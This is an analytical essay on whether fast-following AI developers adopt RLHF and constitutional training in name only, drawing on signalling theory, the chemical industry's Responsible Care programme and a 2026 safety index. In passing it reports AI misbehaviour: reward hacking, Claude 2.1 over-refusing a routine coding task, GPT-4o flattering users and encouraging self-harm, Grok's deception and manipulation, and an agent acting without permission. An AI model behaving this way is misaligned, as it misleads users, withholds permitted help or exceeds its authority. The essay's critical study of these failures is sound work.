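# Do Less Careful AI Developers Adopt Safety Techniques in Name Only?

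## What do RLHF and constitutional training do, and what would it mean to adopt them in name only?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and constitutional training are two ways to shape the answers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. In RLHF, a developer trains the model to produce answers that get high ratings from people, or from a second model that predicts those ratings. In constitutional training, an AI judges and revises answers using a written set of principles, and its judgements replace some of the human ratings. OpenAI and Anthropic published influential versions of these methods in 2022, and both presented them partly as ways to make models less harmful.

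Other developers have since adopted these techniques, including fast followers, companies that reach similar capabilities some months after the leaders, partly by using published methods. Some of these companies say they train with human feedback or written principles, yet publish little evidence that they tested whether the resulting models are safe. This raises the suspicion of nominal adoption, which means using or citing a safety technique without the data, testing and release decisions that would make it reduce risk. Whether the suspicion is fair depends a good deal on what the techniques do, because they have many uses besides safety.

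### RLHF, step by step

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. At that stage it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large base model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies the right name and then continues with fragments of web pages.

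*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned such a model, GPT-3, into an assistant called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then provided the human feedback by ranking between four and nine of the model's own answers to each of some 33,000 prompts.

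From the comparisons the researchers fitted a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single score, $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

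Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. OpenAI's reward models correctly predicted the preferences of raters whose data they were trained on about 72% of the time, and those of other raters about 70% of the time. The raters agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

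The last step optimises the language model against the reward model. Stripped to its core, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, which gives each possible answer a probability; $x$ is a prompt from the training set and $y$ is an answer that $\pi$ generates. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those prompts and answers, so the first term is the expected reward. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this step. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have drifted from the old ones, and is zero when they are identical. $\beta$ sets how heavily the developer penalises drift. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement. *RLAIF vs. RLHF*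 (2023) explains that without the penalty, the language model can produce low-quality or unnatural text that the reward model scores highly, a failure known as reward hacking.

The formula has no safety term, so any safety this step instils must come through $r$, and therefore from the prompts the developer chose and the instructions it gave its raters.

### Constitutional training, step by step

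Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF only to be helpful. They gave it prompts that invite harmful answers. In one, the user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then told the model to criticise its answer using a written principle and to rewrite the answer to address the criticism. In the rewritten answer, the model calls the hacking an invasion of privacy and advises against it. They repeated the criticism and rewriting four times for each of 182,831 prompts, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. They then trained a new model on the revisions, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

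The next stage is RLHF with an AI model, instead of people, judging harm. The revised model writes two answers to a harmful prompt. Another model compares them using a principle, such as choosing the less harmful answer, and the probabilities it assigns to the two options become the label. Anthropic combined 182,831 of these AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained one reward model on both sets, and optimised as before.

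The "constitution" is therefore less like a law than the name suggests. Its principles shape the model through revisions and labels, and the model can fail to learn them. The researchers also say they chose the 16 principles in the original experiment in an ad hoc way for research purposes.

### The same algorithm with different data

A company that cared nothing about harm would still want RLHF, because it makes a model much more useful to customers for little extra compute. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The added training took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Lambert describes preference training as a requirement for releasing a good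 model since late 2023. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call RLHF a default ingredient and note that it makes an erratic base model usable.

Constitutional training also has commercial attractions. Anthropic's earlier assistant often dodged sensitive questions, while the one trained with a constitution almost never did, which makes it more candid and a better product. The method is also cheaper, since by Lambert's figures a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison costs less than a cent. The principles need not concern harm, and Bai and colleagues expected that the method could set a model's writing style, tone or personality.

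A developer can thus truthfully report using either technique while having almost no data about safety. InstructGPT came closer to this than its reputation suggests. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness during training, even when a user asked for something harmful, and asked raters to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, the model in most cases does what the user says even when that could lead to harm. For example, it was more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic.

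An example with invented figures shows how much the data matters. Two developers each buy 100,000 comparisons and run identical code. Developer A uses 20,000 of them for harmful requests, and its raters choose a refusal over a compliant answer nine times in ten. Developer B's comparisons all concern ordinary requests, where raters favour the answer that does what the user asked four times in five. Suppose that B's reward model extends this preference to harmful requests, since its data contains no examples to the contrary. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's reward model scores refusal higher for harmful requests by $\ln 9$, about 2.2, and B's scores compliance higher by $\ln 4$, about 1.4.

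In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, the trained model's odds between two answers equal the starting model's odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. If the starting model is evenly split between refusing and complying, and $\beta$ is 1, A's model refuses 90% of the time and B's refuses 20% of the time. If both developers optimise harder by halving $\beta$, the figures become 99% and 6%. More RLHF has made A's model safer and B's more dangerous, but both companies can describe the change in the same words.

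Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran something close to this experiment, comparing a model trained only on human comparisons about helpfulness with one also trained on comparisons about harm. They used a third model, fitted to crowdworkers' ratings, to score answers to 64 held-out hostile prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 4. As training went on, the helpfulness-only model became more harmful and the other became less so. The researchers warn that the scoring model may be poorly calibrated, so these trends are more trustworthy than the exact scores.

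Training data can also make a model too cautious. In 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 declined to explain how to "kill" Python processes on a server, a routine computing task. Users blamed such refusals on "too much RLHF". Lambert thinks this is inaccurate because the developer's guidelines for curating data determine the balance between caution and usefulness, and RLHF implements it.

### Training, evaluation and safeguards

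People often mistake a statement about how a developer trained a model for a statement about how the model behaves. Training changes a model, while a safety evaluation tests it for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. A safeguard is anything that limits harmful use. It can be part of the model, such as a learned habit of refusing, or separate from it, such as a filter that blocks certain answers.

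The second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), places RLHF in the innermost of several layers of protection, with filters added at deployment and monitoring afterwards. Developers use several layers because each one sometimes fails. Human feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete, and attackers given ten attempts to get a hostile instruction past a leading model's defences succeed about half the time. The layers also make it hard for outsiders to tell why a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, since the refusal may come from training or from a filter. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and they do not have to install the filter.

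Developers measure their models constantly while training them, and those measurements should be distinguished from evaluations by a separate group. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the two separately. Google trained the model on example answers produced in a way "loosely inspired by Constitutional AI", then used reinforcement learning on feedback from humans and from a model that grades answers against set criteria. Automated tests guided each round. A group outside the development team then ran what Google calls assurance evaluations. The developers saw the broad findings but not the individual prompts, so that they could not tune the model to the test. If Google had published only the training details, readers would have learned how the model was trained but very little about how it behaves.

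Training for safety cannot replace such a test, because it optimises the reward model's score, which is only a proxy for the quality of the answers. Typically, Lambert writes, the score keeps rising while quality peaks and then falls. Anthropic saw a mild case when it overtrained its constitutional models and they began telling hostile users "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Its researchers also warned of a larger problem, which is that their method, by reducing the need for human feedback, makes it easier to release systems that people have not thoroughly tested or observed.

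### Four gaps between the name and the thing

Between announcing a safety technique and releasing a safer model, a developer can fall short in four places.

1. It did not use the technique.
2. It used the technique, but not for safety.
3. It used the technique for safety, but never tested whether that worked.
4. It tested, but no result could have affected the release.

These are gaps of use, purpose, testing and consequence. Only a gap of use makes the statement "we trained our model with RLHF" plainly false, and even then some cases are unclear. Lambert observes that people now apply the label to several overlapping methods, including direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without building a separate reward model. Many of the popular public datasets for such training contain no human judgements, because a leading AI model did the rating. A fast follower that trains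 on one of these and advertises "human feedback" is using the term loosely, and whether its claim is false depends on the exact wording.

A gap of purpose is a matter of degree. Developer B had no comparisons about harm, but a real company might have a few hundred among a million, and there is no agreed number at which RLHF becomes safety training. A developer can also disclose the gap, as in the InstructGPT paper, which states what the training put first. The gap becomes a problem when someone offers the same training as evidence of safety. This is safetywashing, which means presenting a product or company as safer than the evidence supports, and it can be done without saying anything false.

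A developer that doesn't test its model adequately may have good data, good intentions and even a safe model, but it doesn't know whether the model is safe. A rising reward score is no substitute for testing, because the optimiser was built to raise that score.

We can rule out a gap of consequence only if a bad result could delay or change a release. Google's evaluators apply launch thresholds for child safety and report to an internal council, which reviews the results and informs the release decision. This is the company's own account, and the council's advice could be overruled, but it is a more specific commitment than a statement that testing took place.

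None of the four gaps proves an intent to deceive. A small team may copy a published recipe and a public dataset and assume that these make its model safe. Engineers may adopt RLHF to make a model pleasant to talk to, and a colleague in marketing may later describe it in good faith as a safety measure. Even a false statement can come from a press officer who misunderstood the engineers. Some developers may well adopt the techniques in name only on purpose, but showing that takes evidence about motive, and the gaps concern only what a company did. A lack of published results doesn't establish a gap either, because a developer that tested carefully and kept the results private looks the same from outside as one that never tested.

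## When does a claim to use a safety technique tell outsiders anything?

Environmentalists faced a version of this problem before AI developers did. Hotels put notices in their rooms asking guests to save the environment by reusing towels, which also saved the hotels money on laundry. The environmentalist Jay Westerveld concluded that the real aim was often profit, and coined the word "greenwashing" for such gestures. Critics say the oil company Chevron spends little on a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California and many millions on television advertisements that feature it.

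In the early 2020s, people who worried about the dangers of AI adapted the word "greenwashing" into "safetywashing". They used it for more than false statements. A company might pick whichever idea of safety suited its product, or use "safety" to mean that a chatbot was inoffensive. It might set up a safety team, show it to journalists and give it little power. If the public gave companies credit for such things, they would have less reason to pay for expensive safety work.

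Hotel towel notices, though an example of greenwashing, probably help the environment a little, and some of the hoteliers who put them up surely mean what they say. Similarly, using human feedback to teach a chatbot to decline crude requests is better than nothing, and the engineers who collected the feedback may be proud of their work. Safetywashing therefore doesn't require cynical motives or a useless technique. It is more useful for outsiders to ask whether a careless company would have made the same claim than to start with the company's motives.

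### What makes an act informative

Economists' standard way to answer this question comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which considers employers who cannot see how able an applicant is. In its example, less able workers are worth 1 to the employer and more able workers are worth 2. Schooling does not improve either group's abilities, but $y$ units of it cost the more able workers $y/2$ and the less able $y$. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ units and 1 to everyone else.

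The less able will skip school if $2 - y^* < 1$, and the more able will attend if $2 - y^*/2 > 1$. Both conditions hold when $y^*$ is between 1 and 2. A diploma then reveals ability perfectly, even though its holder learned nothing useful at school.

The diploma works because it costs the two groups different amounts. Macmillan's *Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems*, a textbook chapter, states the requirement in terms of net benefit, which must vary between types of sender. That version suits AI developers better, since much of what they do in the name of safety also earns them money. Let $B$ be what a developer gains if outsiders believe it is careful, in contracts won or scrutiny avoided. Let $c$ be the net cost of some act, meaning its expense minus any benefit it brings regardless of what outsiders believe. The act separates careful developers from careless ones when

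$$c_{\text{careful}} < B < c_{\text{careless}}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $B$ is $10 million, that RLHF costs $2 million, and that it brings in $20 million of extra revenue by making the model pleasant to use. Its net cost is then minus $18 million for careful and careless developers alike, so both will use it, and would do so even if nobody cared about safety. If four developers in ten are careful, an outsider who hears that a developer used RLHF should still put the chance that it is careful at 40%. Similarly, Spence wrote that if education is too productive for its cost, everyone will invest heavily in it and it may stop working as a signal.

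Suppose a developer lets an outside evaluator test its model before release and publish the results. Fees and delay cost $3 million, and a bad published result costs $20 million in lost business. The chance of a bad result is 10% for the careful developer's model and 60% for the careless developer's. The total expected cost is therefore $5 million for the careful developer and $15 million for the careless one. If $B$ is $10 million, the careful developer gains $5 million by agreeing to the test, while the careless one would lose $5 million and so declines. Outsiders can therefore learn something from a developer's agreement before they see the result.

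How much outsiders learn from a claim of independent testing depends largely on the evaluator's right to publish. If developers can hide a bad result, the test costs either developer $3 million, so both agree to it, and outsiders learn no more from "independent experts tested our model" than from "we used RLHF". An easy test has the same effect. If the careless developer's model, like the other developer's, has only a one in ten chance of a bad result, the expected cost is $5 million for both, and both agree to the test.

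By the same arithmetic, a developer that skips the test is not necessarily careless. A small, careful developer that would gain only $4 million from being believed will not pay an expected $5 million for the test, so it skips the test just as careless developers do. Spence gives a similar case in which schooling is available only in amounts of one unit or three. Three units are not worthwhile even for able workers, and one unit is too little to set them apart. Careful AI developers could likewise be unable to set themselves apart if their only choices were a full outside evaluation and a sentence in a model card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its training, tests and limits.

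Spence also shows how a credential can persist even when it conveys no information. In some of his examples, everyone gets the same schooling because employers would assume that anyone without it was less productive. Model cards may keep mentioning alignment training for the same reason. Once customers expect the phrase, they notice when it is missing, even though they learn nothing from it.

Spence's model leaves out reputation because he limited it to people who, like job seekers, enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. AI developers release one model after another, and a developer that expects to be around for years may tell the truth about its safety work even when a lie would bring no immediate penalty. This can reassure outsiders only if a lie would have a fair chance of being discovered. The claim "we trained with RLHF" is usually true, so there is no lie to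 discover. A developer takes more of a risk when it states how many comparisons concerned harm and how often the finished model failed, because someone could later show that the figures were wrong.

### Policies that stay on paper

Sociologists who study organisations describe companies as less unified and calculating than the signalling model assumes. Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them to, and gain legitimacy and resources whether or not the structures help with the work. For example, a building needs No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, "regardless of their enforcement". Economic analyses reassure investors even if nobody reads them, and after a failure managers can use them to show that they acted prudently. When official rules get in the way of daily work,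 organisations tend to keep the rules and let the work go on separately, which sociologists call decoupling.

Meyer and Rowan expect ceremony to matter more, and efficiency less, when outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect every car, for example, but they have no comparable way to inspect a school's graduates. Users of a chatbot find out within minutes whether it writes decent code, but most will never find out whether it would help a patient attacker. We should therefore expect the part of RLHF that makes a model useful to be real. If any part is nominal, it will probably be the part that concerns safety, although both parts are called RLHF.

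In a second form of decoupling, an organisation follows its policy, but the policy fails to serve its purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this a gap between means and ends, and argue that it is now more common and more consequential than the gap between policy and practice. A developer might buy thousands of comparisons about harm, train on them carefully, and release a model that still complies when a user rewords a dangerous request. An auditor who checked only whether the training took place would find no problem. Of the four gaps between a technique's name and the technique itself, only the gap of use, where the developer never applied the technique, is plainly a failure to carry out a policy.

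*Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) explains that the second form is most likely where observers struggle to see what organisations are doing, to connect it with what happens, and to measure the result. Wijen's examples are sustainability standards, such as labels for timber and fish, but the description also fits AI safety well. He warns that strict, uniform requirements get organisations to comply but leave less room for the judgement that a complicated goal demands, so closing the gap between policy and practice can widen the one between means and ends. For example, nearly every chatbot developer would comply with a law requiring them to train with human feedback, but the law might change very little.

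Wijen also lists three things that stop organisations from complying in opaque fields: lack of attention, motivation and knowledge. Only lack of motivation necessarily reflects badly on a developer. A team of twenty people may have nobody who knows how to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. It may trust that the leading developers' published recipe will make its own model safe, without knowing how much the recipe leaves out. The developer of an open-weight model may also believe that whoever deploys it is responsible for safeguards. This view is reasonable because a children's tutor and a tool for security researchers need different limits, and the deployer knows which one it is running.

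Explanations like these probably account for many cases, but they have implications that outsiders can check. A developer that relies on deployers to add safeguards has good reason to tell them how the model behaves without any, which requires testing the model and sharing the results. A developer with too few staff to run tests can say so. If it instead offers RLHF as grounds for confidence, the staff shortage explains only the missing tests. Whatever the explanation, the user bears the same risk. In the signalling model, a "careless" developer is one whose AI model is more likely to fail, which can include a well-meaning but overstretched team.

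### The chemical industry's experience

Evidence from the chemical industry shows what can happen when companies adopt safety practices voluntarily and nobody outside checks. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied Responsible Care, a programme that the industry's main American trade association set up in 1989. By then, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

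Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain practices but didn't limit how much firms could pollute. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes" without saying by how much, and King and Lenox observe that a firm could meet it by using less office paper. Firms assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to verify it. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and at the time of the study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

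The study used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity and compared every facility's emissions with the amount they would predict from its size and line of business. This kept members from looking dirty just because they were big.

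Firms that polluted more than their size and line of business predicted were more likely to be members, as were firms in dirtier lines of business and firms with well-known names. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members on this relative measure. The difference was modest, at about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox ran a stricter analysis, which in effect tested whether a firm's rate of improvement changed when it joined or left the programme. They describe the evidence for slower improvement as weak. The firmer result is that they found no sign of members improving faster.

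Meanwhile, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and the decline sped up after 1990, mostly among non-members. Many members could therefore truthfully say that they followed Responsible Care and that their emissions were falling, although the study gives no reason to think that following the program caused the decline.

King and Lenox acknowledge that members might have reported their emissions more fully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier than they were. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later reached a harsher conclusion in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, which followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used statistical methods designed to account for differences between firms that join and firms that don't. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to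 comparable plants, in a period when the plants they studied were cutting pollution by about 4% a year. Members' plants do seem to have had fewer accidents over the same years, though the estimated reduction varies more than fourfold with the method. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial debate among economists about voluntary pollution programmes in general, with some finding them quite effective and others finding them useless or worse.

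Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when firms fail to regulate themselves. A firm with something to hide can benefit from the good reputation of the others, and it gains more from doing so than a clean firm does. The comparison with AI holds in this respect, because fast followers can benefit from the leaders' credibility by adopting their vocabulary.

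Responsible Care and the use of RLHF differ in other ways. Responsible Care required its members to report each year on more than 100 practices, whereas a developer can say it uses RLHF without joining anything. But RLHF acts directly on the product, while a management code may never affect how a factory operates. The largest difference is in measurement. King and Lenox could do their study because the law required factories to report their emissions, and they remark that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. No comparable register records what chatbots help people do. The chemical study therefore makes it plausible that adoption nobody checks attracts laggards and fails to reform them, but we cannot use it to estimate how often that happens among AI developers.

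King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry, whose association inspects its members' plants. Twice the association passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which then inspected the plant itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. The chemical industry later moved some way in this direction. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quoted the industry's reply that it had introduced a mandatory security programme with outside verification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* dates compulsory independent certification for all participants to 2005. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance. In Spence's terms, such checks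 make membership more costly for the firms that would most like to hide behind it.

### Can a public commitment change practice?

Some scholars of corporate communication think this criticism of talk is too harsh. *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), by Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, argues that a gap between a company's words and its conduct on social responsibility is not necessarily bad, because it can stimulate improvement. Their later paper, *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), defines aspirational talk as an organisation's description of itself that its current practices cannot yet live up to. Once a company has published such a description, journalists, campaigners and its own employees can hold it to its words, and it may find changing its conduct easier than explaining the gap. The scholars point to research on banks that adopted the Equator Principles, a set of environmental and social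 standards for financing large projects. That research describes a "creeping commitment", in which the banks gradually talked themselves into doing more.

Christensen and colleagues do not claim that this always happens. A company is more likely to keep a commitment if someone with authority makes it in public, if critics are watching, and if employees want to live up to it. Vague wording makes it easier to get everyone to agree at the start, but it later lets the company deny that it promised anything specific. When every company announces lofty goals, audiences also stop expecting the goals to matter. Christensen and colleagues call this "aspirational inflation".

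Employees can also become discouraged. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, a study of a cosmetics company that had won sustainability awards, found that high aspirations raised employees' moral expectations, so they could see lapses as hypocrisy. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) argues that a company that keeps repeating flattering words to itself can cause its employees to disengage.

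The argument is hard to apply to AI developers because of how they usually word their claims. "We trained our model with RLHF" describes finished work and contains no promise that a critic could enforce. The argument applies better to a written constitution, which describes behaviour that the model may not yet show, or to a commitment to test every model before release. Such statements could lead a developer to change its practice, but only if they were precise enough for an outsider to recognise a breach, somebody looked for breaches, and the developer lost something it valued, such as customers or staff, when they were found. A company that sells to hospitals and banks might well face such losses, but one that gives its models away to strangers who mainly want something cheap has much less to fear.

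Members of Responsible Care cleaned up no faster than other firms, even though its principles were public, chief executives signed the yearly self-assessments, and the association held thousands of meetings and forums a year at which leading firms could press the laggards. The emissions data were public too, but to show that members lagged, King and Lenox had to weight hundreds of chemicals by toxicity and write a program to match thousands of factories' emissions reports to a business database that listed how many people each factory employed. A published constitution will put little pressure on an AI developer unless someone does comparable work on its models.

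## What do fast followers claim, and what safety evaluation do they publish?

Several groups have begun that work by checking what AI developers publish about their own models. One of the most detailed recent comparisons is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index covers nine developers, using evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026, from model cards, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and a questionnaire. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the field. The other six are Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China.

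None of these six companies publishes a behaviour specification, a document setting out how it wants its model to behave. If one of them advertised constitutional training, outsiders would have no constitution to read, although the company might keep a private one. Outsiders would learn even less from a claim to use human feedback, since nearly every developer uses it. They can learn more from published tests, which vary widely among the six companies.

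### What the six companies report

Meta publishes the most. More than fifty pages of its safety report on the model Muse Spark cover whether the model could help people make chemical or biological weapons or break into computer networks, and whether it could escape human control. For the weapons tests, Meta included a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack if released without safeguards, so it rated the unprotected model "high risk". It judged that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", the level at which its rules allow release.

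Readers learn much more from this than from a statement that Meta trained its model to be safe, because they can see how much depends on the safeguards. But they still have to take a lot on trust. The institute's reviewers complained that Meta does not disclose thresholds in its safety framework, which makes it hard for outsiders to check a verdict of "moderate". Meta also reported no tests of whether the model could manipulate people.

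Meta published less in 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) criticised the company for releasing its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, although the framework did not commit Meta to publishing one.

xAI covers similar ground in a few pages. Its model card for Grok 4.1 compares the model with others on questions about biology, chemistry and failed laboratory experiments, and on hacking exercises. Grok did about as well as its competitors at hacking and much worse than human experts. xAI also measured whether the model lies under pressure and whether it tells users what they want to hear, and reported increases in both deception and manipulation.

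A company that ran tests purely for show would have had good reason to leave those last results out, so their publication counts in xAI's favour. But xAI did not assign the model a risk level, and the reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. They also found no tests of whether Grok could speed up AI research. xAI's main problem therefore seems to be that, although it ran tests and published unwelcome results, outsiders have no sign that any result could have stopped the release.

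Z.ai's technical report on its model GLM-5 includes a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark that measures whether an AI can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Anthropic uses the same benchmark to assess whether its models could assist cyberattacks, but Z.ai does not connect its score to any assessment of risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final round of safety evaluations, but the institute found no details of what those evaluations covered or how the model did. Of the six companies, Z.ai comes closest to claiming that it tested for safety without publishing any results.

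The institute found no mention of tests for dangerous abilities in what Alibaba published about Qwen 3.5 Max, DeepSeek about V4, or Mistral about Mistral Large 3. It looked for tests concerning biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming against human control, and manipulation. However, the reviewers praised Alibaba for being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and for its response to an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission.

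Adopting a safety test in name only requires a company to claim that it uses the test. The suspicion of nominal adoption therefore doesn't fit especially well when a company says nothing about testing for dangerous abilities. Such a company may be careless, or it may test in private, but it has not misled anyone about this testing.

The safety commitments that companies have signed are better evidence for the suspicion. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral have not published a safety framework, a written policy that states which risks a company tests for and what it will do if a threshold is crossed. The reviewers still gave all four some credit for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference". In Spence's terms, signing is too easy to separate careful companies from careless ones.

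Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, is not among the institute's nine companies, so these findings cannot be extended to it.

### How reviewers graded the evidence

The institute sorted its evidence under 37 indicators in six domains and gave it to seven outside experts in AI research and governance. Each expert graded companies in the domains they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's grade for a domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall grade is the average of its six domain grades.

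| Developer and model | Tests of dangerous abilities or tendencies found by the institute | Risk assessment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Muse Spark | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | D+ | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, deception and manipulation | D- | F |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | A hacking benchmark, outside any risk assessment | F | D- |
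| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | None | F | D- |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None | F | F |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | None | F | F |

The risk assessment grades are the most relevant to whether companies adopt safety techniques in name only. They cover a company's own tests for dangerous abilities, how hard its testers tried to elicit them, and trials that measure how much a model helps people do harm. They also cover independent review of the company's tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. The highest grade in this domain was a C+, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received.

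The institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* raises this as a caveat to the results. These views are a reason to rely more on the evidence tables than on the letter grades, because a worried reviewer might give an F where a calmer one would give a D. Neither reviewer can change whether a model card contains a test for help with biological weapons. The institute's staff may have overlooked a document, but anyone who finds one can point it out.

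Small differences in the overall scores also mean little. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba 0.87 on a scale that runs to 4.3, which is effectively a tie given that a handful of reviewers chose their own weights.

The risk assessment grades also depend heavily on what companies publish, so a low grade for a company that publishes little is not independent confirmation that it is careless. The separate current harms domain measures more closely how the products behave, because it combines safety benchmarks with reported incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C- in that domain, ahead of Meta's D-, although Meta documents its tests far better.

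The reviewers marked Meta down for incidents that a smaller company would have had less opportunity to cause. Among other things, they cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. It would be unfair, then, to conclude from the grades that Z.ai's models are safer than Meta's. But the reversal is a reason not to judge how a company's products behave by the length of its safety report.

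### Does releasing the weights shift responsibility to the user?

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts such as its own. It argued that because its models are open-weight, the businesses that use them decide how to adapt and deploy them, and can add the safety controls they need. It also said that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else is risky, and that open models, which outsiders can examine, are a check on that power.

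Mistral has a point about the index. One indicator rewards companies for preventing users from removing a model's safeguards through further training (fine-tuning). Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight developers can make this difficult but can't guarantee that no one will do it, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They also agree that open weights allow more independent research. For example, DeepSeek's release of R1 let outside researchers study the safety of a near-frontier model.

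The argument about responsibility is weaker. A bank that deploys a Mistral model can add a filter to stop customers from misusing it, but a criminal who downloads the same model is his own deployer and will not add one. Criminals don't need much skill if somebody else has already removed the model's safeguards. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues, and modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and identifies highly motivated attackers as the concern.

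Mistakes in open-weight models are also harder to correct. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, because it cannot retrieve the copies.

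These differences make claims about RLHF less reassuring when the weights are open. Training a model to refuse may protect ordinary users, but an attacker can train the refusals away. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data may work better, because an attacker has less to recover from a model that never learned the subject. Casper and colleagues report that the protection seems to last when developers filter out whole areas of science or engineering, although one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. They also complain that model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered or how much computing power this used. Open-weight developers who filter carefully could distinguish themselves by publishing those figures.

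In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that existing tests, mostly designed for closed models, do not account for the particular risks of open ones, and they propose four approaches that would. Only one family satisfied all four, and most satisfied none.

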